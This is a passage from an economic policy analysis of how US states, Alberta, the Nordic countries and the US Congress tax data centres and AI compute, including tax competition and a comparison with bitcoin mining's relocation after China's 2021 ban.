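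States are also subject to a federal government, and the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between them. Chirinko and Wilson (2017), in *Tax Competition among U.S. States*, cite a case that reached the Supreme Court in 2006 over whether state investment tax credits could violate the clause. Few nations have a comparable authority above them, apart from members of the European Union, which restricts state aid. Chirinko and Wilson also note that virtually all states limit their own budget deficits. A state that loses revenue usually has to cut spending or raise another tax, whereas a national government can borrow.

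### Tax breaks in most states

At least 37 states offer incentives to data centres, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported in Fitzgerald's *Data center tax breaks are on the chopping block in some states*. The most common is an exemption from sales tax on servers and other equipment, which JLARC had counted in 34 states. Minnesota adopted one in 2011, Maryland in 2020 and Michigan in 2024. Michigan's runs until at least 2050. The conditions for qualifying vary widely. Maryland requires $2 million of investment and five jobs, while Virginia's standard terms are $150 million and 50 jobs.

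The cost of these exemptions has risen much faster than legislators expected. Virginia gave up $1.6 billion in 2025, 118% more than the year before. Georgia expects to lose at least $2.5 billion in 2026, more than seven times its previous estimate. Good Jobs First, a watchdog group that tracks business subsidies, made both comparisons. It also found that at least 14 states do not disclose how much they lose (Fortune, 2026). Illinois does disclose its losses, and the number of exempt projects there rose from six in 2020 to 27 in 2024.

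The rising cost of these exemptions mostly reflects the AI boom and isn't evidence that states were bidding harder. An exempting state already charges no sales tax on servers, so it can't lower the rate further, and the revenue it gives up grows with every dollar companies spend on equipment.

It is harder to show that states copied one another. State and town officials did compete, according to the Associated Press, and lobbyists encouraged them to. NetChoice (2024), a trade association of internet companies, gave Minnesota's legislators a chart of how long neighbouring states' exemptions lasted and warned that Minnesota could not offer companies the same certainty. Wisconsin had passed a permanent exemption in 2023, while Minnesota's was due to end in 2042. The chart is good evidence of pressure to match other states, but Minnesota's legislators tightened their terms in 2025.

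States could also have reached the same policy independently. The Tax Foundation, which shares Korinek and Lockwood's objection to taxing inputs, argues that exempting a company's machinery is good tax design. Some states do exempt business machinery in general, but many tax it and exempt data centres only if they promise enough investment or jobs. A legislature that wanted to stop taxing inputs would have no reason to exclude small businesses, so these conditions suggest the aim was to attract large projects.

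### Virginia's exemption and its new tax

Before he left office, Virginia's governor Glenn Youngkin proposed extending the state's exemption from 2035 to 2050. The state Senate instead voted in 2026 to end it on 1 January 2027. Companies would again have paid at least 5.3% tax on their equipment, and the state would have recovered a projected $1.6 billion a year. Seven Republicans and 21 Democrats voted for the change.

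The Data Center Coalition, which represents the industry, said the tax would "effectively halt investment". Richard Stuart, one of the Republican senators, thought it would not slow construction at all. Neither prediction was tested, because Democrats in Virginia's House of Delegates wanted to keep the exemption. The new governor, Abigail Spanberger, was also wary of breaking the state's commitments to companies that had already invested. Her concern would apply even if no other state offered a tax break, so fear of competitors was not the only reason for resisting repeal.

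The dispute left Virginia without a budget until late June, days before the deadline. The compromise kept the exemption and added a tax on the electricity that data centres use. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2028, and collection begins in September 2026. The tax covers facilities with at least one megawatt of power and cooling equipment, and applies to electricity that operators generate as well as electricity they buy. Operators owe it regardless of the data centre's age or whether they claim the exemption, according to National Law Review's *Virginia Adds Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026).

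The state can put at most $600 million a year from the tax into its general fund, and it refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, data centres reach that cap when they use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average draw of 6.2 gigawatts. The budget includes $1.2 billion from the tax over two years, so the state evidently expected to reach the cap in both. If data centres used 20% more electricity than that, refunds would reduce the effective rate to about 0.9 cents.

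When Virginia's electricity tax raises less than the $600 million cap, the state loses revenue if a data centre leaves, as in the standard model of tax competition. When the tax raises well over the cap, the state keeps $600 million whether or not the data centre stays, and the remaining operators receive smaller refunds. Virginia would still lose jobs and local property tax, but it would have no reason to lower the electricity tax to protect the revenue from it.

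For a 100-megawatt data centre running at full load, the tax comes to $9.6 million a year. If the tax were permanent, it would reduce the project's value in the Carnegie model by about $65 million, roughly as much as a five-week delay. Ending the exemption would have cost more. On equipment estimated earlier at $1.8 billion, a 5.3% sales tax comes to $95 million each time the company buys new chips, compared with $39 million in electricity tax over the four years those chips last.

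The two taxes also fall on different compute. A sales tax on servers applies to equipment that a company has not yet bought and could still install in another state. The electricity tax also applies to data centres that are already running and are unlikely to move, so it should drive out less compute for each dollar it raises. Legislators may not have chosen it for that reason. Louise Lucas, the senator who led the campaign for repeal, told WVTF in June that she would have preferred another method, but "we had to get a budget".

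Virginia's settlement may not last. *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, August 2026) advised operators to plan for further changes. Some legislators have promised to try again to end the exemption as early as 2027, and the budget set up a group to report on data centres before then.

In 2025 Minnesota ended the sales-tax exemption on electricity for its largest data centres, charged them a fee for their electricity use, and tightened its rules, including those on water. Companies there pay sales tax on servers but then claim it back, according to the University of Georgia's *UGA Data Center Evaluation Report*, written for Minnesota's legislature. Ohio's governor went further and imposed a moratorium on the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, according to the National Taxpayers Union, which wants states to keep such exemptions.

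### Alberta's hardware levy

Alberta had no exemption to withdraw because it does not tax data-centre equipment through sales or property taxes. In August 2025, after six weeks of consultation with the industry, the province announced a 2% levy on the computer hardware in large data centres connected to its grid. The law passed in December 2025, and the levy takes effect on 31 December 2026.

The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Financial Statutes Amendment Act, 2025 (No. 2)* (2025) applies the levy to data centres with at least 75 megawatts of electricity capacity. It counts related companies' sites together, so an operator can't avoid the levy by splitting one campus into several small ones. A tenant that uses 10 megawatts in a shared 100-megawatt building also owes the levy.

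The levy is lighter than 2% of the equipment's price each year. Mondaq's *Powering The Cloud* gives the formula:

(45% of the cost of equipment under four years old + 15% of the cost of older equipment) × rate

At the 2% rate, the operator of a $10,000 server pays $90 a year for three years and $30 a year after that. The total over the first four years is $300, or 3% of the price.

Operators can then subtract the levy from their provincial corporate income tax and carry any unused credit forward for seven years. A data centre with $1.8 billion of new equipment would owe a levy of $16.2 million in its first year. EY's *Canada* (2026) gives Alberta's general corporate tax rate as 8%, so the company would need about $203 million of taxable profit to use the whole credit that year. With that much profit, it would pay no more than it would without the levy.

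The levy therefore works like a minimum tax. A company with high taxable profits pays its normal corporate tax, and a company with little or none pays the levy. Many operators may have little taxable profit for years, because Canadian tax rules let them deduct the cost of new equipment quickly. A growing data centre can therefore have taxable losses even while it earns plenty of cash. The province does not refund unused credit, and Mondaq warns that the credit could expire before such a company can use it.

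The Alberta government said in its announcement, as published by Town and Country Today, that the credit is meant to keep the province "one of the most attractive jurisdictions in North America". A province unworried about losing investment could have charged the levy on top of corporate tax. Alberta instead chose a levy that brings in money early from companies that might otherwise pay nothing for years, but adds little to the tax a profitable company pays over the long run.

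The rate also depends on where the electricity comes from. In the original plan, a data centre that relied on the grid paid 2%, one that generated its own power but kept a grid connection paid 1%, and one with no connection paid nothing. The Legislative Assembly of Alberta's *Fiscal Measures Statutes Amendment Act, 2026* (2026), a bill the government introduced in March 2026, would base the rate on how much grid power a data centre actually uses. A data centre that takes 20% of its electricity from existing plants on the grid and generates the rest on site would pay 1.2% under the 2025 law and 0.4% under the bill.

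The technology minister, Nate Glubish, denied that this was a tax break. He told the Western Standard, in *Government of Alberta proposes legislation to apply actions from Budget 2026*, that it restored the original policy after officials had investigated and dismissed a suspected loophole. The change would still cut the levy by two thirds for the data centre in the example. Besides attracting investment, the reduction favours on-site generation, which leaves more grid power for everybody else. Virginia's tax, by contrast, treats on-site and grid electricity alike.

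| Charge on a 100-megawatt data centre with $1.8 billion of equipment | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| Virginia's sales tax, if the exemption ended | $95 million |
| Alberta's levy at 2%, with no credit used | $54 million |
| Virginia's electricity tax, if renewed | $39 million |
| Alberta's levy at 0.4%, with no credit used | $11 million |
| Alberta's levy, if the company can use the whole credit | No extra tax |

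Companies complained about the levy but do not seem to have left. In *Data centre firms want clarity on Alberta’s ‘surprise’ AI infrastructure levy* (Hemmadi, 2025), the head of the data-centre company eStruxture said in an interview that such measures made people "press 'pause' for a little bit". eStruxture had begun building a 90-megawatt data centre in Calgary and was not changing its plans. Amazon and another developer asked for more details.

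In July 2026 Meta announced a data centre in Sturgeon County, Alberta, worth more than $13 billion. The announcement, *Meta makes historic investment in Alberta* (BOE Report, 2026), presents the project as proof that a government can set firm rules and still attract investment. Alberta's levy did not deter this one very large company. But Meta plans to build new gas-fired generation on the site and could qualify for a reduced rate, and it may be able to credit whatever it pays against corporate tax. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of how companies would respond to a levy without those concessions.

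### Racing or riding a seesaw

Chirinko and Wilson tested whether states generally follow one another's tax cuts, using data on business taxes in the 48 contiguous states from 1965 to 2006. (This is Daniel Wilson of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, not the Wilson who surveyed the theory.) In 1968 no state had an investment tax credit, which lets a company subtract part of the cost of new equipment from its tax bill. By 2006, 24 states had introduced one and the average credit had grown, which at first sight looks like a race to the bottom.

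Chirinko and Wilson compared each state's taxes with a weighted average of other states' taxes, giving nearby states more weight. States may influence each other at the same time, so this comparison alone does not show which state is responding to which. To address this, Chirinko and Wilson looked at tax changes linked to election results in other states. For example, a new governing party in Illinois may change taxes there, but its election should not directly alter taxes in Wisconsin.

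They made two further adjustments. First, they included other states' taxes from earlier years, because capital takes years to move. Second, they accounted for national events, such as a jump in energy prices, that might lead many states to change their taxes at once, and allowed each state's response to differ. With both adjustments, states tended to move their taxes in the opposite direction from other states, whereas without both they seemed to copy one another, as most earlier studies had found.

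When other states raise their investment credits by one percentage point, a state eventually lowers its own by about 0.62 points. When other states cut their corporate tax rates by one point, a state raises its own by about 0.22 points, though this estimate falls just short of statistical significance at the usual level. Chirinko and Wilson call this pattern a seesaw. They conclude that taxes on capital fell mainly because states faced the same pressures, and that restricting tax competition would probably do little to stop the decline.

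Their explanation depends on what residents want from government. When other states raise taxes, capital moves into a state and its residents' incomes rise. If residents are satisfied with their public services, they prefer to take the gain as a tax cut. When other states cut taxes, capital leaves and the state raises its rate to protect those services, as did the country in the earlier example that needed to collect a fixed 400. If residents wanted more public services as they grew richer, the model would predict that states follow each other's cuts.

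The result for investment credits holds up well. Chirinko and Wilson tried about 1,000 combinations of election data, and 95% of them showed a statistically significant seesaw and none showed a significant race. The evidence is weaker for other measures. When they used the taxes states collected from companies as a share of business income, the seesaw was fragile.

If states raise their tax rates when their neighbours cut theirs, then each cut would not prompt another. Rates could still be lower than the states would choose together, because each state could ignore what its neighbours gain when capital leaves it.

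Tax breaks for data centres may also spread differently from general business tax cuts. Cutting corporate tax gives up revenue from every profitable company, whereas exempting servers gives up revenue only from data centres. If legislators believe that most of those data centres would otherwise have gone elsewhere, an exemption looks almost free. That belief can be badly wrong. Georgia's official estimate of the share of data-centre construction attributable to its exemption fell from 90% in 2022 to 30% in 2025.

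### Why governments are tightening now

By March 2026, more than a dozen states were cutting back or rewriting their tax exemptions for data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (2026). Maine has since ended its business-equipment tax exemption for data centres that open in August 2026 or later, and Washington State has ended part of its sales-tax exemption for servers, as Thomson Reuters reports. The governor of Illinois asked for a two-year pause in tax breaks, and the governor of Arizona wants to abolish that state's exemption. Legislators in New York, Oklahoma and Vermont proposed temporary bans on all new data centres.

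Canadian provinces are also becoming stricter about large data centres. NetNewsLedger's *Alberta Moves to Restrict AI Data Centres* (2026) describes a Manitoba bill that would allow higher electricity prices and special levies for them. Alberta's government introduced a bill in November that would keep data centres of 10 megawatts or more at least 600 metres from homes and restrict building on good farmland. Ontario is working out which projects should get grid power, with an emphasis on jobs and economic development.

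If states normally move in opposite directions, it is odd that so many are now moving in the same one. A shared shock is the most likely reason, and rising electricity bills are an obvious candidate. The governor of Illinois cited them when he asked for his pause. President Trump, who had promoted data-centre construction in 2025, also mentioned them in January 2026 when he said technology companies must "pay their own way".

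Local opposition has also grown. Dozens of American communities are fighting data centres at zoning meetings. In Alberta, Rocky View County paused new proposals in July 2026, and more than 100 people protested against Meta's project in Sturgeon County, according to the Western Standard article *Alberta's technology minister says he wants Alberta to be the smartest*. A politician who expects to lose votes by hosting a data centre has less reason to offer it a tax break, whatever other states do.

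A government risks losing less investment by imposing a levy when data centres want more power than its grid can supply. In September 2025 Alberta's grid operator had requests for more than 20,000 megawatts from data centres, while the province's peak demand was about 12,000. The operator thought the grid could reliably take about 1,200 in the near term, and two projects have since received all of that, according to BLG's *Data centre regulation in Alberta* (2026). Many of the requests were probably speculative, but even if a levy had deterred most of the serious applicants, the province could still have allocated all the available grid power.

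So governments may be stricter because hosting is worth less to them, or because they have more applicants than they can serve. Either way, they would still care about taxes elsewhere, and their choices suggest that they do. Virginia kept its exemption and gave its new tax an expiry date. Alberta made its levy creditable. In 2024, Georgia's legislature voted to pause the state's exemption for two years, but the governor vetoed the bill.

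Many of the new rules also make data centres pay for costs they impose locally. Alberta, for example, requires them to fund the grid upgrades they need. In theory, charges of this kind survive tax competition. Virginia's electricity tax is a stricter test of whether a levy can survive it, because the money goes to the general budget.

The tightening could nevertheless weaken competition for a time. Each state that drops its exemption leaves the next with fewer rivals that still offer one. But the states that keep theirs become more attractive, and a few with plenty of electricity could draw many projects away from the rest. Virginia's electricity tax expires in mid-2028, and legislators will have to decide whether to renew it. By then, power may be easier to find in other states.

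## What national governments have done

No national government appears to charge a levy specifically on AI compute. Virginia's electricity tax is a state tax, and it applies regardless of what a data centre computes. National politicians have mostly produced speeches, white papers and bills, many vague about what they would tax. Pasquale Tridico, a member of the European Parliament, said in 2024 that Europe should tax AI but admitted he was unsure how, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

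The closest equivalent to a compute levy in national law is the ordinary electricity tax that data centres pay along with other businesses. The Nordic countries provide the best evidence because they are neighbours with cold climates and clean power that have competed for the same projects. Since 2023, three of them have withdrawn the low tax rates they offered data centres.

### Holidays and cheap power

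India has promised foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators a 20-year tax holiday, until 2047. Uzbekistan offers exemptions and discounted electricity. The World Bank (2026) cites both in warning that countries could undercut one another in a race to the bottom, straining their budgets and leaving the public with too much of the risk. But these two offers do not show that either government was responding to another country's policies.

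A tax holiday is worth most to a company that expects large taxable profits in the host country, while cheap power saves a company money from the first day, even if it is making a loss. India's holiday would cover five generations of chips if a company replaced them every four years, as in the Carnegie model.

Breaking a long-term promise to investors may be expensive. When Spain cut the subsidies it had promised renewable energy investors, they brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investment in energy. Johansson, Kriström and Falck (2023) report in *Assessing the welfare effects of electricity tax exemptions in general equilibrium* that Spain had paid €825 million by June 2020. They thought Sweden might face similar claims for ending a tax break for data centres, but were not sure the treaty would apply.

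### How the Nordic countries cut their electricity taxes

Norway introduced a reduced rate in 2016 for data centres drawing more than 5 megawatts, and lowered the threshold to half a megawatt in 2017. The aim was to attract large data centres, including those of international companies, as Finance Minister Jens Stoltenberg recalled in a letter attached to the Storting's Finance Committee's *Innst. 183 S (2025–2026)* (2026). (The Storting is Norway's parliament.)

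Sweden cut its electricity tax for data centres from 32.5 öre per kilowatt-hour to 0.5 öre on 1 January 2017. The full tax had been about as high as the price of the electricity, so the cut nearly halved what a data centre paid for power. Officials cited competition from other countries as a reason for the cut. A government commission argued in 2015 that Sweden needed stronger incentives because energy was cheaper in neighbouring countries, and the government added in 2016 that other countries already had similar tax regimes (Lind, 2021, *Attracting Multinational Tech-Companies Through Environmental Tax Incentives*).

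This is good evidence that competition influenced Sweden, but it does not show that Sweden cut its rate in response to Norway's cut. The Swedish commission wrote before Norway introduced its reduced rate. Sweden also already taxed steel and paper mills at the same very low rate, and the government presented the change as equal treatment for a new industry.

Finland taxed electricity for large data centres at a lower rate of 0.05 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, in the same class as manufacturers and professional greenhouses. Denmark has a similar rate without a special rule for data centres, because any business registered for value-added tax can reclaim all but 0.4 øre (about 0.05 euro cents) per kilowatt-hour of the electricity tax, according to the accounting firm BDO.

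| Country | Relief for data centres | Withdrawn | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Reduced rate from 2016, extended to smaller sites in 2017 | 2023 | To stop supporting cryptocurrency mining |
| Sweden | 0.5 öre instead of 32.5 öre from 2017 | July 2023 | High power prices and scarce electricity |
| Finland | 0.05 cents instead of 2.24 cents | July 2026 | Need for revenue |
| Denmark | Refund of all but 0.4 øre, open to most businesses | Still in force | |

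The Swedish and Finnish rates were the lowest that European Union law allows. Sweden had created its low rate to protect heavy industry from foreign competition, and later extended it to data centres. If there was a race to the bottom, as the rates alone suggest, it was mostly over steel and paper.

### What Sweden got for its money

By 2021, Sweden's energy tax cut for data centres had cost the state just over 1.3 billion kronor. The government had forecast that 235 companies would use it, but only 80 did, and most of the money went to a few large companies, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Poorly prepared initiative on reduced energy tax for data centres* (2022).

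This was partly because the Swedish tax agency ruled in September 2018 that only the company controlling the servers could claim the relief. Facebook and Amazon run their own servers, so they kept it. Many Swedish operators lost it because they rent out space to customers who bring their own servers. Lind reports that several of these operators closed because they could not afford the ordinary rate. They probably had thin margins, and they were competing with nearby rivals that paid almost no tax.

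The effect on large foreign investors is less clear. Facebook came to Luleå, in northern Sweden, in 2013, before the cut. Amazon and Microsoft opened Swedish data centres after it, in 2018 and 2021. The government had predicted 260 permanent jobs at Facebook's site, but Swedish news media later counted 56.

Johansson and colleagues asked whether the cut left Sweden better off. In their model, a foreign-owned data centre exports its services and sends its profits abroad, so Sweden gains only from taxing it and selling it electricity. If the price of electricity stays the same, a small tax cut pays for itself only if electricity use rises by a larger percentage than the tax falls. For a cut from 32.5 öre to 0.5 öre to pay for itself, use would have to be 65 times what it would have been without the cut.

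Their estimate from national data showed a response well below that threshold. Company data suggested that the relief led recipients to use more electricity, though the size of the effect varied widely. They found no strong evidence that the policy passed a cost-benefit test. Their company data ended in 2020. They did not count jobs, one of the government's main reasons for the relief, but they found that data centres with no employees had received it.

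### Why the low rates ended

Sweden's government proposed ending its electricity tax relief for data centres in September 2022. It argued that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought unprecedented electricity prices for households, and that data centres should have the same incentive to save power as other service businesses. It also expected electrifying the economy to take far more electricity than Sweden generated. The relief ended on 1 July 2023.

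Norway withdrew the reduced rate from all data centres in 2023 because of cryptocurrency mining. Parliament had voted in the 2019 budget to deny the rate to miners alone, but the government dropped that plan after critics said it would be hard to apply and might break European state aid rules. Data centres now pay the general rate of 7.13 øre per kilowatt-hour, about 0.6 euro cents.

Sweden and Norway made their decisions within about a year of each other, and neither cited the other's decision as a reason. The European energy crisis is a more likely cause than imitation. Sweden's market was still growing very fast in 2025, according to the trade publication Capacity. But the AI boom was raising demand almost everywhere by then, so the tax may still have deterred some companies.

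### Finland's refund that never came

Finland kept its low rate for three more years, then dropped it mainly to raise revenue. The government had decided not to raise value-added tax on sweets and chocolate, and in spring 2025 it chose to end the data-centre relief to make up some of the revenue, according to a debate in the Finnish Parliament. On 1 July 2026 the rate rose from 0.05 to 2.24 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly 45 times the old rate.

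The increase is about €19 million a year for a 100-megawatt data centre at full load. It would reduce the value of a new project by roughly $150 million, slightly less than a three-month delay would, based on scaling the electricity figures in the Carnegie model.

The Finnish Parliament's Finance Committee, in *Betänkande FiUB 28/2025 rd* (2025), expected the change in data centres' electricity tax to raise €47 million a year at first. The government assumed that international markets set the price of computing, so companies could not pass the tax on and their profits would fall by about the amount of the tax. It therefore expected to lose €11 million of corporate tax in 2027. That estimate may be too high, because the 37 data centres operating in Finland in 2024 paid only €7.7 million in corporate tax altogether (Nykänen, 2026, *Energiateollisuus turhautui datakeskus-veivaukseen*). These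 figures suggest why a government might prefer to tax a data centre's electricity rather than its profit.

Industry witnesses told the committee that the tax rise would endanger planned investments and make Finnish taxes less predictable. The prime minister's party worried that Google would abandon large projects in Kajaani and Muhos, according to the broadcaster MTV Uutiset. In October 2025 the government promised a replacement. Google then paused its expansion over the tax, Kavanagh reported in late November in *Google pauses Finland expansion over government proposal to raise tax* (2025).

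On 5 December the cabinet's economic policy committee agreed to prepare a ten-year refund worth up to €30 million a year, nearly two thirds of what the tax rise would bring in. Prime Minister Petteri Orpo said the government wanted to ensure Finland could compete for investment, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Hallitus linjasi*. But he also said not every project needed public support. To qualify, a data centre would have to register with the authorities and either use its waste heat or meet a stricter efficiency standard.

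The cap would have reduced the refund per kilowatt-hour as the industry grew. One estimate in the committee's report is that data centres could use another 17.5 terawatt-hours a year if every project under discussion went ahead. Spread over that much electricity, €30 million is less than 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with a tax increase of 2.19 cents.

The coalition parties quarrelled over the details of the refund for months, then dropped it in September 2026. Finance Minister Riikka Purra explained that Finland's appeal to investors did not depend on tax subsidies, according to Xinhua's *Finland drops planned financial support for data centers* (2026). By October companies had announced 145 data-centre projects in the country, more than one new project a week since the start of the year. Google alone planned three data centres costing €15 billion, according to Interfax's *Финляндия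 может замедлить строительство новых дата-центров из-за дефицита энергомощностей* (2026).

Google's pause may have been a bargaining move, or demand for AI may have grown enough to outweigh the tax. Purra's claim is plausible on this evidence, but it has not been tested much. Companies that announced projects before September may still have expected the refund, and the announced projects may not be completed.

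### When the grid matters more than the tax

Denmark offers data centres the lowest electricity tax of the four, but operators can benefit only if they are connected to the grid, and Denmark may not be able to connect them. In August 2026 it introduced an emergency law that lets the energy ministry replace the first-come, first-served grid queue and put most data centres at the back, according to IENE's *Denmark Publishes Emergency Grid Law That Puts Data Centers Last* (2026).

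Finland is preparing a similar law that would sort requests into four groups. Households and small businesses would come first, and large data centres would be in the third group with heavy industry. An operator could move up a group by providing its own flexible generation. Tatu Pahkala, the Finnish official in charge, said he and his colleagues had followed the example of Denmark and Ireland, according to MK's *Нет тока для IT* (2026).

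Interfax reports that the Finnish bill could delay new data centres by up to a year. In the Carnegie model, a delay that long costs an American project more than three times as much as Finland's tax increase would. The governments that most influence where the next Nordic data centre is built may therefore be competing, or declining to compete, through waiting times for grid connections rather than tax rates.

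### The taxes before the American Congress

The United States has no federal levy on compute, but several members of Congress proposed one in 2026. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the tax-writing committee in the new Senate, turned his staff's August white paper into a draft bill in the autumn.

| Sponsor | Form | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Draft bill | Tax on data-centre revenue, with the rate undecided and higher for the largest cloud companies |
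| Gallego | White paper | 10% tax on data-centre revenue |
| Moreno | Bill | Tax equal to any state or local incentive that a large AI data centre receives |
| Warner | Bill | AI data centres lose immediate write-offs unless they meet a green building standard |
| McDonald Rivet | House bill | Data centres above 50 megawatts lose immediate write-offs and relief for investing in poor areas |

An immediate write-off lets a company deduct the whole cost of its equipment in the first year instead of spreading it over several. The total deduction is the same, so the company gains only by paying its tax later. By the earlier estimates from the Carnegie model, a levy on revenue at the 10% rate Senator Ruben Gallego proposes would cost a project roughly 15 to 28 times as much as losing the write-off.

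Wyden's staff propose exempting internet infrastructure, small company IT departments, and small local operators that do not serve the largest cloud companies. All but the largest operators would also pay no tax on the share of a data centre's assets that entered service before 2024. If $1 million of equipment dates from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, the operator would pay a fifth less.

This exemption is fair to companies that invested before anyone mentioned a tax. But it means that Wyden's tax, unlike Virginia's electricity tax, would fall mainly on new data centres, which a company could still build in another country.

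The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff leave foreign data centres for later, but they do cover data centres in space. The operator of an orbital data centre would owe the tax on services sold to American customers, and if it claimed to be foreign, those customers would have to withhold the tax from their payments. This is in effect a use-based levy. Its logic does not depend on the servers being in orbit, so Congress could extend it to servers in Canada.

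### When a revenue tax exceeds the profit

Michel, who works at the libertarian Cato Institute, supports his warning about total tax rates with an example. He uses a model data centre from the Tax Foundation, a research group. The data centre has $220 million of revenue and $33 million of profit before tax, a margin of 15%. Existing federal, state and local taxes on it range from 24% of profit in Charlotte, North Carolina, to 80% in Santa Clara County, California. A 3% tax on revenue would add $6.6 million, or 20% of profit, so taxes in Santa Clara would take all the profit. If the margin were 10%, total tax would exceed profit in four of the twelve places he considers.

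At Gallego's rate, the same data centre would owe $22 million. Total tax would rise to about 91% of profit in Charlotte, the lowest-tax place on the list, and would exceed 100% anywhere it was already more than a third of profit.

The arithmetic is right but slightly overstates the burden. If the company can deduct the new tax from its taxable profit, the total in Santa Clara is about 96%. More importantly, Michel's example holds prices fixed. If every American operator owes the tax and customers can't find cheaper compute elsewhere, a price rise of about 3% covers it. Operators can't raise prices if customers can easily switch to untaxed servers abroad, as Finland's government assumed about its own data centres. The objection is strongest if compute is as mobile as critics of a levy believe.

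By Michel's figures, taxes also vary widely within one country already. The tax gap between Charlotte and Santa Clara is 56% of profit, nearly three times what a 3% federal tax would add. California still has a data-centre market, though a small one.

The Cato Institute also objects to ending write-offs, arguing that they are not a subsidy. A company that can't deduct the cost of equipment immediately pays tax on money it has not yet earned back. This is a reasonable argument for letting every industry write off its equipment immediately, and it also explains why a repeal limited to data centres would work as a small levy on chips.

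### What Congress might pass

The sponsors have a strong motive, because voters in the November elections favoured limiting data centres in 52 of the 53 local ballot measures decided by mid-month, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). But Democrats will have only 55 or 56 senators, so they would need four or five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. President Trump would then have to sign any bill that passed.

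Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) calls a separate data-centre tax law unlikely, but says Congress could add a tax to legislation it has to pass anyway, such as a highway bill that needs more than $100 billion of new revenue or the next increase in the debt limit. Akin and Mayer Brown are law firms that would earn fees for advising clients on new taxes, so they have some reason to make such taxes sound imminent.

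Akin expects a bill removing existing tax breaks to pass more easily than a new tax on revenue, because some Republicans already support removing them. The Tax Foundation estimates that Senator Mark Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, or about $3 billion a year. That is less than half a per cent of what the largest cloud companies are spending on data centres this year. Because the amount is so small, the proposal most likely to become law is also among the least likely to move compute abroad.

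### Whether governments watch their rivals

Governments cited rival countries when cutting taxes and domestic problems when raising taxes. These stated reasons may reflect what was persuasive more than what caused the decisions, since lower taxes in neighbouring countries are an obvious argument for a cut but don't help justify a rise. Sweden would have needed a public reason to help Facebook and Amazon whether or not it feared losing them to Norway.

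Better evidence comes from how governments acted when a tax rise was already under way. Finland wanted to raise €47 million a year but offered to give most of it back because it feared losing investment. It changed its mind about the refund after projects kept coming and the grid began to run short of capacity. Competition seems to have influenced the Finnish government while it believed investment was scarce, but much less once power became scarce.

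Norway shows how competition can restrain a levy even after a special low rate has ended. In March 2026 most of the Storting's finance committee rejected even a study of a higher rate for data centres, partly because it could make Norway less attractive to them. But Stoltenberg's letter gave other reasons: he thought that data centres were hard to define in law, that a special rate could break state-aid rules, and that nobody had identified a harm that justified one. Those reasons could have led to the same decision without competition from other countries.

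So far, each Nordic country that withdrew its electricity tax relief for data centres has raised the tax only to the ordinary rate. Purra's Finns Party proposed higher electricity taxes for data centres in October 2026, according to Helsinki Times' *Finns Party targets immigrant benefits in €9 billion savings plan*. If Finland adopts them and the rate exceeds what other businesses pay, the tax would be much closer to a true compute levy.

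The tightening may also spread from country to country. A Finnish Parliament (2025) presentation listed the Swedish and Norwegian withdrawals as background to Finland's own, and Finnish officials openly borrowed their grid rules from Denmark and Ireland. A restriction abroad gives a government evidence that the policy can work, and it leaves companies with fewer places to go. Neighbours' policies, which could drive a country's rates down, can therefore push them up while every grid in the region is under strain.

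Security concerns, however, make hosting data centres more valuable to governments. Norway's committee wanted the government to consider whether the country needs data centres under Norwegian or European control. In the United States, Representative Ted Lieu, a likely chair of a proposed House committee on AI, has warned that blocking construction would push it abroad and that the country has to keep building to stay competitive with China. His party has just won an election in which many of its candidates opposed new data centres.

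Electricity taxes still differ widely between the Nordic countries. A 100-megawatt data centre at full load would owe just under €20 million a year in Finland, about €5 million in Norway and less than €0.5 million in Denmark. Denmark's queue makes it a poor alternative to Finland for now, so Norway is the main rival. If new projects shift from Finland to Norway now that there will be no refund, tax would be one likely explanation, but Finland's new grid rules could have the same effect.

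## Evidence from bitcoin mining, carbon pricing and corporate tax

Finland and its neighbours have had only a few years to react to one another's taxes on data centres, which is too short to show where rates will settle. Bitcoin miners, heavy industry and multinational companies have faced different charges in different countries for longer. Bitcoin mining physically resembles AI compute most closely, while carbon pricing has the most thorough studies of leakage. Corporate tax has the longest record of governments responding to one another.

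### Where bitcoin mining went after China's ban

Bitcoin is a digital currency without a central bank. Miners run specialised processors that make huge numbers of guesses, competing to add the next batch of transactions to its ledger, and the network pays the winner in new coins. The hashrate is the total number of guesses these processors make per second, counted in exahashes (billions of billions). A mining farm needs electricity, cooling and an internet connection. Estecahandy (2023) argues in *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* that a mining farm, unlike a data centre, can go wherever it earns the most.

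China's share of world bitcoin mining fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before any ban, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*. The government announced a ban in May 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that world hashrate fell 38% in June. It reached its lowest point, 57 exahashes a second, on 27 June, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). By 21 December it had recovered to 194, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it reached a record 248.

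| Share of world hashrate | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | About 1.6% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

The 2026 figures come from *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026), an industry estimate that is not strictly comparable with Cambridge's earlier estimates.

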